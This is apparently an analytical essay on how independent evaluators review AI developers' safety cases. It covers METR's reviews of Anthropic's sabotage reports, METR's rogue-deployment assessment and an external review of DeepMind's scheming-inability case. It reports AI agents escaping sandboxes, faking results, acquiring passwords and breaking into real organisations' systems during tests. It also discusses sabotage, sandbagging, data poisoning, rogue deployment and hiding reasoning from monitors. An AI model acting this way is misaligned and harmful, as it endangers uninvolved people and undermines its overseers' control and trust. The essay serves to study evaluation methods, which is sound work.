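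Later results are mixed. Purcell and Gero (1996) found fixation among mechanical engineering students but little among industrial design students, whose training encourages them to look for unusual solutions. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) reduced fixation by telling people which features of the sample were faulty and asking them to avoid them. That would be hard to do for a list of threats, because whoever warned the evaluator would first need to know what the list had left out.

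Inventing threats is more like inventing designs than like estimating a profit. But Jansson and Smith asked their designers to solve a problem, not to criticise the sample. An evaluator asked to find gaps in a list will probably do better than someone who has only glanced at it.

Auditors sometimes respond to a gap in a company's process by running more tests on that process. *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* tested senior auditors on a scenario in which a company's faulty controls led it to omit critical inputs from an estimate. The auditors needed a different kind of test, because examining more samples from the company's process can't show what the process leaves out. A third of them ran more tests on the faulty process anyway. An evaluator uneasy about a safety case with nine risk pathways could make the same mistake by doubling the tests on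 each pathway.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people often judge a risk by how easily they can imagine things going wrong, so they may badly underestimate it when some dangers are hard to imagine. A detailed list of threats makes those threats easy to imagine, and a threat missing from the list may not worry anyone. After reading ten pages on how a customer might trick the bank's chatbot, Amara can picture that fraud vividly, while fraud by an employee remains a vague possibility.

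### The wording of the top claim

An unbiased evaluator could still miss a threat because the claim under review doesn't cover it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, illustrates his method with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, which means following the user's guide to treat the listed conditions. The claim doesn't cover a nurse using the pump for another condition, even if nurses often do so.

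The claim also depends on a hazard log, because the argument addresses the hazards recorded there, which include infection and giving too much or too little insulin.

Threats can also be left out when a developer divides a broad claim into narrower ones. The top claim in Barrett and colleagues' example is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support it, one that the system wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks and the other that it poses no risk of novel ones. But an AI agent might break into another company's server by a well-known method because that is the quickest way to finish its task. The top claim covers this risk, but neither sub-claim does, because the agent isn't helping an attacker and the attack isn't novel. An evaluator who tests only the two sub-claims may therefore never look for it.

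A numerical threshold can also narrow an evaluator's view. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer might prefer a weaker claim that it can support with more confidence, such as a claim that cyber harm has less than a certain percentage chance of exceeding a certain sum of money. If that sum is $1 billion, an evaluator checking the claim has no reason to count 1,000 thefts of $100,000 each.

When an evaluator considers only the threats in the developer's safety case because the developer asked her to, warning her about cognitive bias won't help. Someone has to change the assignment or give her the time and authority to examine other threats.

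### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence had hired another company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out how the aircraft had been judged safe.

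Haddon-Cave's review (2009) concluded that escaping fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct. This danger had been in the design for decades, and the safety case was meant to find such dangers. But many people working on the case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as Hawkins quotes him, and concluded that the case would have saved the aircraft if it had been prepared with proper skill and care.

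QinetiQ did not stop any of this. Haddon-Cave found that it never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed employee to a crucial meeting, and signed off BAE Systems' work when it plainly should not have. QinetiQ was a separate company with relevant expertise, but it gave the Ministry of Defence little independent judgement.

The Nimrod safety case is good evidence that people who already believe a system is safe can miss its main danger when they write a safety case. It is weaker evidence that reading a safety case narrows a reviewer's view of the threats, because QinetiQ's main failing was that it hardly checked the work. A diligent adviser could have objected to the many hazards the safety case left open without identifying any new threats.

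Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning that the people responsible for the aircraft should write them, not consultants. The new name might encourage those people to look harder for danger, but the risk case would still come from the organisation whose system was under review, unlike one that a second team writes.

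### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on accidents involving software, thinks the problem lies in safety cases themselves as well as in careless authors. Hawkins summarises three of her criticisms. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence for that conclusion and ignore evidence against it. They often write the case after the system is finished, when it can no longer influence the design and there is more pressure to approve the result. The work can also turn into producing a document that satisfies a requirement and then goes unused.

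Leveson wants engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe. Defenders of safety cases agree with much of this, but say authors can do this within a safety case.

Hawkins proposes a six-stage method. The developer drafts part of the argument about how it has reduced the risks. Before drafting the next part, it looks for possible challenges to what it has written, chooses ways to address them and puts those into practice. An independent reviewer then examines the argument, and the developer keeps the case up to date as the system and its use change. Hawkins treats each claim as a proposal to test, so for the insulin pump the developer tries to find out whether the pump is safe instead of assuming that it is. The method responds to Leveson's complaint about writing the case too late, because a challenge can still change the design.

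Barrett and colleagues consider blind spots inevitable when developers assess their own systems, so they recommend using both internal and external challengers explicitly to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. They provide a checklist of defeaters, or reasons for doubt, for arguments that a model cannot cause cyber harm. They also suggest how a developer can prioritize doubts, based partly on how much each one threatens the conclusion and how much effort it would take to resolve.

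These proposals answer the criticism about confirming evidence fairly well, because they reward people for finding problems, but they are a less convincing remedy for missing threats. A checklist reminds a reviewer of defeaters that somebody has already thought of, but she may also limit herself to what it lists. The challenger can object that the hazard log is incomplete, since Hawkins requires a safety case to show that the developer has identified all the hazards. To support that objection, she has to think of a hazard that isn't in the log, and in Hawkins's method the independent reviewer starts after the developer has drafted the argument and answered its own challenges.

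Reading the case also has benefits, because an evaluator who knows how a system works can rule out impossible attacks and notice weaknesses that an outsider would not guess.

### When both sides miss the same threat

If a developer and an evaluator both conclude that a model is safe, most people will be more confident than if only one had. Tversky and Kahneman warn that this confidence can be misleading. People trust a prediction more when the information behind it is consistent, but information is often consistent because its sources overlap. Overlapping sources make a prediction less accurate than independent ones would.

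The effect on missed threats is easy to calculate. Suppose the developer misses a particular threat with probability p, and the evaluator misses it with probability q. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability pq. If the misses have a correlation r, the probability becomes:

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events. Their covariance is the probability that both happen, minus pq. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)), gives r. Solving for the probability that both happen gives the formula.

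If each party misses the threat 20% of the time, the results are as follows:

| Correlation r | Chance that both miss the threat | Chance that the evaluator catches it if the developer has missed it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, both parties miss the threat three times as often as they would if their misses were unrelated. The evaluator is equally skilled in every row, but she helps the developer much less if she tends to miss the same things. The correlation could also be negative, which would mean the evaluator is particularly good at finding what the developer overlooks, as a fraud investigator might be when reviewing software engineers' work.

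The formula also shows when reading the case first helps. Suppose the developer again misses 20% of threats. An evaluator who hasn't read the developer's case misses 30%, and her misses are uncorrelated with the developer's, so both miss 6% of threats. If she reads the case first, she understands the system better and misses only 10%, but her misses now have a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's, so both miss 8%. Reading the case first would reduce the share that both miss only if the correlation stayed below one third. These numbers are invented, and estimating the real ones would require a record of many threats that proved genuine and who missed each one.

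Keeping evaluators away from the developer's case may make their mistakes less correlated with the developer's, but it won't necessarily make them independent. Software engineers learned this when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and combining the outputs by vote. The method works best if the teams make unrelated mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested whether they do, using 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Students at two American universities wrote the versions separately, all from the same specification.

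Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, far more often than if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students made similar mistakes in them without copying from one another.

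The same could happen with evaluators who have never seen a developer's case. They may have studied the same subjects as the developer's staff, worked at the same companies and learned about AI risk from the same papers. Using AI models as evaluators could raise the same problem. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play the experts on a panel that estimates the probabilities in a safety case, because others could then reproduce the result. If those models learned from much the same data, using ten of them may add little to what one could provide.

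## What changed when METR stopped reviewing Anthropic's case and wrote its own assessment?

Laboratory studies can only suggest how people will behave when they review a safety case. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has both reviewed several developers' cases and written its own risk assessment, so the two kinds of work can be compared outside the laboratory. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published three reviews of documents in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk. In May 2026 it also published an assessment of four companies, including Anthropic, on a question it had chosen itself. METR continued to review developers' cases after that, and on 20 October 2026 it published a review of another section of an Anthropic risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

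### The two sabotage reports

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic supported its nine pathway arguments with three general claims: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) follows the same structure. In a table with a row for each claim and pathway, METR judges the information and the reasoning and says whether it agrees.

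METR had more than nine weeks for this review, from 20 August until it received a version of the report on 26 October. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for instance that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

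The list of assumptions led to a correction. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad motives out of its written reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

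METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned aims "instinctively", without writing anything down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. The published review lists 12 issues, three of them significant. Eleven concern the strength or clarity of Anthropic's evidence and reasoning. Only one, which METR classed as minor, concerns a means of attack that Anthropic had paid too little attention to. Anthropic had considered whether a model could spoil safety experiments, but METR pointed out that it could also slow safety research by steering a team towards unhelpful projects.

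METR also agreed that low risk on each of the nine pathways implied low risk of sabotage overall, and rated both the reasoning and the information "sufficient". Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed only eight pathways, leaving out the one about leaks that sabotage the developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives the shorter list the same ratings. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop or merge the pathway, but an evaluator with its own list of threats could have checked both versions against it.

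METR had less time for this second review. It received the report on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and METR finished an updated review the next day. Anthropic again gave METR the unredacted text and a draft internal critique, and it answered more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had two major objections. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. METR marked its own view of this claim "uncertain", because a model may behave well when it recognises an artificial test. METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.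 But five had originally said this was likely or already possible and changed their answers after the company followed up with them, which METR worried had put pressure on them.

In this review, METR also identified more gaps in Anthropic's coverage of threats. Anthropic had mainly addressed misaligned goals that arise in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR replied that such goals might also arise in earlier stages. Anthropic had also argued that its staff would probably notice if misaligned ideas spread among copies of Claude inside the company. METR objected that the ideas could spread among customers' copies first and reach the company later. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped both objections.

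The remaining gap concerned other AI companies. If one of them used Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards, Claude might have better opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic. METR wanted the report to state the assumption that no other major developer was using Claude this way. It had found this assumption in Anthropic's own pilot report and noticed that the new report lacked it, so Anthropic had already thought of the threat.

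METR (2026) published both versions of its review, so readers can follow what happened to its objections. It recommends the first version. For the pilot, METR published only the final version, but noted that a previous draft had contained 23 issues. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review but allowed it. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

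### Faster research before full automation

The clearest case of METR adding a threat came in its May 2026 review of "Risks from automated R&D", a section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic claimed that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model posed more than a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a draft internal review and again answered more than two dozen questions.

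This time, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of how staff used the model was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

A simple calculation shows why this is a separate threat. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI learns to do half of the work almost instantly. If people do the other half at their old speed, the project takes five weeks. If AI takes over a share f of the work in this way and the remaining steps must be done in sequence, research becomes 1/(1−f) times as fast, or ten times as fast when f is 90%. The company would still need its researchers, so an argument that AI can't replace them would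 not rule out the acceleration. The calculation leaves out other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power.

Despite these criticisms, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

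Six months later, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report drew on interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remained in control of the work. METR had said this development was missing from Anthropic's argument, but the figures don't show that it will lead to a catastrophe.

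Anthropic limited what METR could publish about these findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other companies go faster too.

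Even when an outside evaluator identifies a threat, the developer still decides when it is serious enough to trigger the developer's own rules. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring that the model had crossed its threshold for speeding up research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi rejects that decision but acknowledges that METR's estimate was for a different, internal model.

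### METR's own assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a company's whole use of AI agents rather than a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the situation between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, asked each which confidential details METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

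METR calls this an "entity-based" assessment because it covers the company rather than a single model. A report on one model may contain little about the developer's practices or the other models it is using. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so a report that appears only at release may come too late. METR designed an assessment that it could repeat at regular intervals.

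METR organised its evidence around whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Means covers whether the agents could start one, motive whether they would want to, and opportunity whether they would be caught.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence in more detail. METR assessed the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

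To assess motive, METR relied heavily on agents' actual behavior. It collected 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped from sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and others had faked results. METR graded incidents by how far the agent had overstepped its instructions and how much it had tried to deceive people. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely did one or the other to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

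In its own assessment, METR put little weight on artificial tests of how models tend to behave. As a reviewer, it could only criticise Anthropic for relying on such tests without examining whether the model recognised them as tests, but now it could use other evidence.

On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. METR also drew on a red-teaming exercise in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic to test the company's monitoring.

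METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

The table compares the threats in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 with those that METR considered in its review and in its own assessment.

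| Threat | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report | METR's review | METR's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back effort across safety research | Listed | Mostly agreed that the risk was low | Not part of the conclusion |
| Sabotage of particular safety research | Listed | Agreed | Not part of the conclusion |
| Hidden flaws in code that help future models | Listed | Agreed | Not part of the conclusion |
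| Poisoning the training data of future models | Listed | Mostly agreed | Not part of the conclusion |
| Model steals its own weights and runs independently | Listed | Agreed | Overlaps with the main question |
| Lasting rogue deployment inside the company | Listed | Agreed | The main question, for four companies |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Listed | Agreed, but wanted an explicit assumption about their use of Claude | Not part of the conclusion, although METR examined four developers |
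| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Listed | Mostly agreed | Outside the scope |
| Misalignment that spreads from customers' copies | Assumed away, according to METR | Raised, then dropped after Anthropic's revision | Not part of the conclusion |

When METR wrote its own assessment, it chose a threat that was already on Anthropic's list. It may have taken the idea from Anthropic, or both may have taken it from the same researchers. METR's conclusion also covers fewer threats than Anthropic's report did. METR's freedom affected the rest of the threat model more than the choice of threat, because it could consider every agent in use at a company and look at four companies together. It could also ask how far an agent might get, whereas in its reviews it asked whether Anthropic had shown that the risk was low.

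### The terms of METR's assessment

METR gained some freedom to publish. The four companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its Opus 4.6 report. But METR says the arrangement was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when the results looked bad. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It says that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to those conclusions.

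A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, not for approval. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR also wanted to stay on good terms with the companies because it depends on them for access. This influenced the project's design, including the option of leaving silently, and made METR slower to contest redactions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which a customer or regulator might have found particularly useful. METR says it nonetheless stands by its conclusions.

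As far as METR's account shows, none of these terms let a company remove a threat from the report. However, METR thanks the companies' staff for helping to work out the process, and an evaluator that needs companies to invite it back has some reason to choose questions they will accept.

### Why the comparison proves little about independence

The reviews and the assessment differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of METR choosing its own question. For the assessment, METR saw more confidential information, which came from four companies. It also had to reach its own conclusion from whatever evidence it could find, rather than judge an existing argument. If METR noticed something new in the assessment, it might also have noticed it in a review with access to the same models and documents.

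Their conclusions are also compatible, although the assessment's sounds more alarming. In the review, METR agreed that Opus 4.6's misaligned actions were very unlikely to enable a catastrophe. In the assessment, it said that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Both can be true if the company would find a small deployment and shut it down before it did much damage.

METR also knew Anthropic's arguments well by the time it started its own assessment. It had spent nine weeks on the pilot report in 2025. It received Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report on 11 February, five days before the assessment window opened, and finished its updated review on 4 March, while the window was still open. If reading a developer's case narrows an evaluator's view of the threats, it could have narrowed METR's view in both the review and the assessment. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show what METR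 would have investigated if it had never seen Anthropic's list.

### The break-ins during testing

A list of threats can also be judged against later incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data.

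In each of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the internet connection was open.

The most serious harm occurred because the fictional company in one test had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

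In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, which it had missed in its first search. An early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January 2026, the month before METR started reviewing Anthropic's report on that model. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Neither of Anthropic's sabotage reports listed this pathway. The nearest entries concerned a model that steals its own weights or sets up a rogue deployment, and the models in these incidents did neither. The harm came from a model doing a task its developer had given it, and the victims had nothing to do with the test. METR did not add the pathway in its reviews, and in its own assessment it reached a conclusion only about rogue deployments. The two sub-claims in Barrett and colleagues' cyber example leave a similar gap.

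The four general claims in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report would not have ruled out the incidents, because they were mainly about whether the model had dangerous goals and could hide them. A model could satisfy all four and still break into a stranger's database. In its September analysis, Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to escape oversight.

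This doesn't refute the sabotage reports. They are about actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, and nobody has suggested that these break-ins did. A missing pathway is also easy to name after an accident. A fair test of a threat list would also count the accidents it had already covered, and four incidents at one company are too few for that.

Still, METR had advised Anthropic in the pilot review to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that "we found nothing concerning" would carry more weight. In January, less than three months after METR published that advice, Opus 4.6 attacked a real target during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. In the meantime, METR said it agreed with the Opus 4.6 report partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That statement was accurate, since the attack did not happen in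 public use. But the attack shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months, which makes the absence of known incidents less reassuring.

The review of the Opus 4.6 report also listed some troubling behaviour. The model was over-eager in tasks on a computer screen, tended to acquire passwords for software services, and often found excuses for incomplete solutions. METR suspected that Anthropic's tests had missed other behaviour of this kind. In its own assessment, METR went further and counted it as overstepping when an agent used exploits to reach the internet or devices it was not meant to use. So by May METR had recorded behaviour much like that in the July disclosure, but as evidence that an agent might be willing to start a rogue deployment. It didn't single out harm to bystanders as a threat.

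METR came closest to looking for missing threats when it collected examples of what agents had done without first sorting them by pathway. Such a list can include behaviour that fits no existing threat model, but someone still has to ask who else that behaviour could hurt.

Developers and evaluators may also find the dangers of tests unusually easy to overlook, because they think of tests as a way to find harm. Anthropic admitted in its July disclosure that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and said that it needs to change how it models such threats. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case involving an outside evaluator, in which AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope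 that affected real people and organisations. By the end of August, METR (2026) had made an initial check of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them.

### Who explains what went wrong

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed within six weeks. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation, and that this belief was arguably reasonable. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had said.

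Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now diagnosed "biased reasoning" in favour of continuing the task and "recklessness" about the consequences. It also reported that the internal model may have stopped by luck, since that model usually kept attacking when the researchers reran it.

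The two explanations lead to different threat models. An investigator who accepted the July account would mainly check network settings and instructions. One who accepted the September account would also worry about what the same model might do in other settings, although Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's own experiments support some concern. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, although each time they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

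METR has argued that independent researchers should lead or closely review investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved, examine the training data, and ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic says that METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it. These terms would let METR look for causes that Anthropic's own analysis had not considered.

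METR does not appear to have published the results by early November 2026. Its November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was a separate project. McCandlish says the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit are also a separate project. METR tentatively planned to repeat its company-level assessment in late 2026, and could then decide whether to include harm to outsiders during testing among the threats it assesses.

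## What did outside reviewers find when they drew their own risk pathways for Google DeepMind's case?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers drew their own risk pathways for a Google DeepMind model and used them to look for weaknesses in the safety case the company had published for it. METR's reviews of Anthropic, by contrast, started from the company's own list of pathways, and METR's later assessment did not test anyone's safety case.

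### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the case in May 2025. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). The argument relies on two abilities, stealth (getting round oversight) and situational awareness (working out and using details of the setting the model is running in).

The first premise is that a misaligned model would need both abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. If H stands for severe harm, S for top human-level stealth and A for basic awareness, the argument runs:

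H → (S and A); not S or not A; therefore not H.

The logic is valid, so a critic has to attack a premise.

DeepMind supported the stealth half of the first premise by comparing the model with an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company or taking it over, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either. It cited expert consensus for the awareness half.

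For the second premise, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In the awareness test, the model gets a task that needs a long answer, but its settings allow only short ones. It can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes its own settings.

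### How the reviewers set up their work

The reviewers came from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which explained the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers first studied Assurance 2.0, a method of building and checking safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer then read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts. After that, they worked together on the case's purpose and scope.

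The safety case left out several basic facts. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, with its 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months, but did not say what would invalidate it sooner. The reviewers considered this a serious gap because the company was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, including planning and situational awareness, which make a product more useful.

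The case also didn't define severe harm. In another paper, DeepMind researchers had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers drew on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale to set their own threshold. They counted harm as severe if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

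This definition gave the reviewers more independence, but it also changed the claim they were testing. One hurricane can easily do a billion dollars of damage without significantly harming humanity, so this threshold is lower. More pathways meet it, including some that require less skill from the model.

Next, the reviewers drew a model of the whole system with eleven components, including the AI's memory and tools, the software that writes its prompts, the monitors that watch it, and the staff who assign and review work. DeepMind had mainly tested one component, the language model itself. The other components matter for situational awareness because a language model that could not otherwise work out which server it is running on may find the server's name in its prompt.

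### Four pathways to severe harm

The reviewers then brainstormed risk pathways as a group and developed four of them, which they sorted into two classes. In a precursor pathway, today's model weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits that weakness. In a harm-materialisation pathway, a model causes the severe harm directly.

| Pathway | Example | Abilities needed, according to the reviewers | Does it involve scheming? |
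|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor: a misaligned model weakens safeguards | It writes a code scanner that skips certain files, and a later model exploits the gap | Awareness probably; stealth helps but is generally unnecessary | Yes |
| Precursor: staff rely on AI too much | Engineers stop understanding the software that the AI writes for them | Neither | No |
| Direct harm: a misaligned model acts on its own | It combines harmless-looking steps to gain control of important servers | Less of both than DeepMind assumed | Yes |
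| Direct harm: an employee makes a mistake | An engineer gives a coding agent too much access, and its changes cause a huge cloud outage | Both help, but neither is necessary | Not necessarily |

The two pathways that involve scheming overlap with the three threats DeepMind had already named, which were sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. The reviewers disagreed with DeepMind mainly about how much ability a model would need. They argued that if AI writes more code than people can check carefully, a model may not need much skill to get a planted flaw through. The argument is plausible, but the reviewers did not test it on a model.

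The other two pathways lie outside DeepMind's three threats because they don't require a model with bad intentions. The reviewers considered over-reliance on AI highly plausible without strong oversight, but rated the plausibility of the first pathway in the table only low to moderate. They therefore found the pathways that most directly challenged DeepMind's argument about scheming less plausible than others.

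In one of the reviewers' scenarios for employee error, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that mistakenly has unrestricted internet access and a powerful account. The agent steals credentials and establishes itself outside the company's control. This resembles the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, which Anthropic disclosed three months after the review appeared.

The match is only partial, because Anthropic's models did not set themselves up elsewhere. A team that writes down enough scenarios will get some right by luck. But METR had not added this pathway when it reviewed Anthropic's list. This is modest evidence that outsiders who draw their own pathways can find dangers that reviewers working from the developer's list miss.

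### Do accidents show that a schemer needs little stealth?

The reviewers mainly challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind claimed that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy.

They offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues put the losses at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, citing an estimate that the outage could cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a faulty change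 reached live systems through a privileged route and ordinary controls failed to stop it, so the damage required no skill at concealment.

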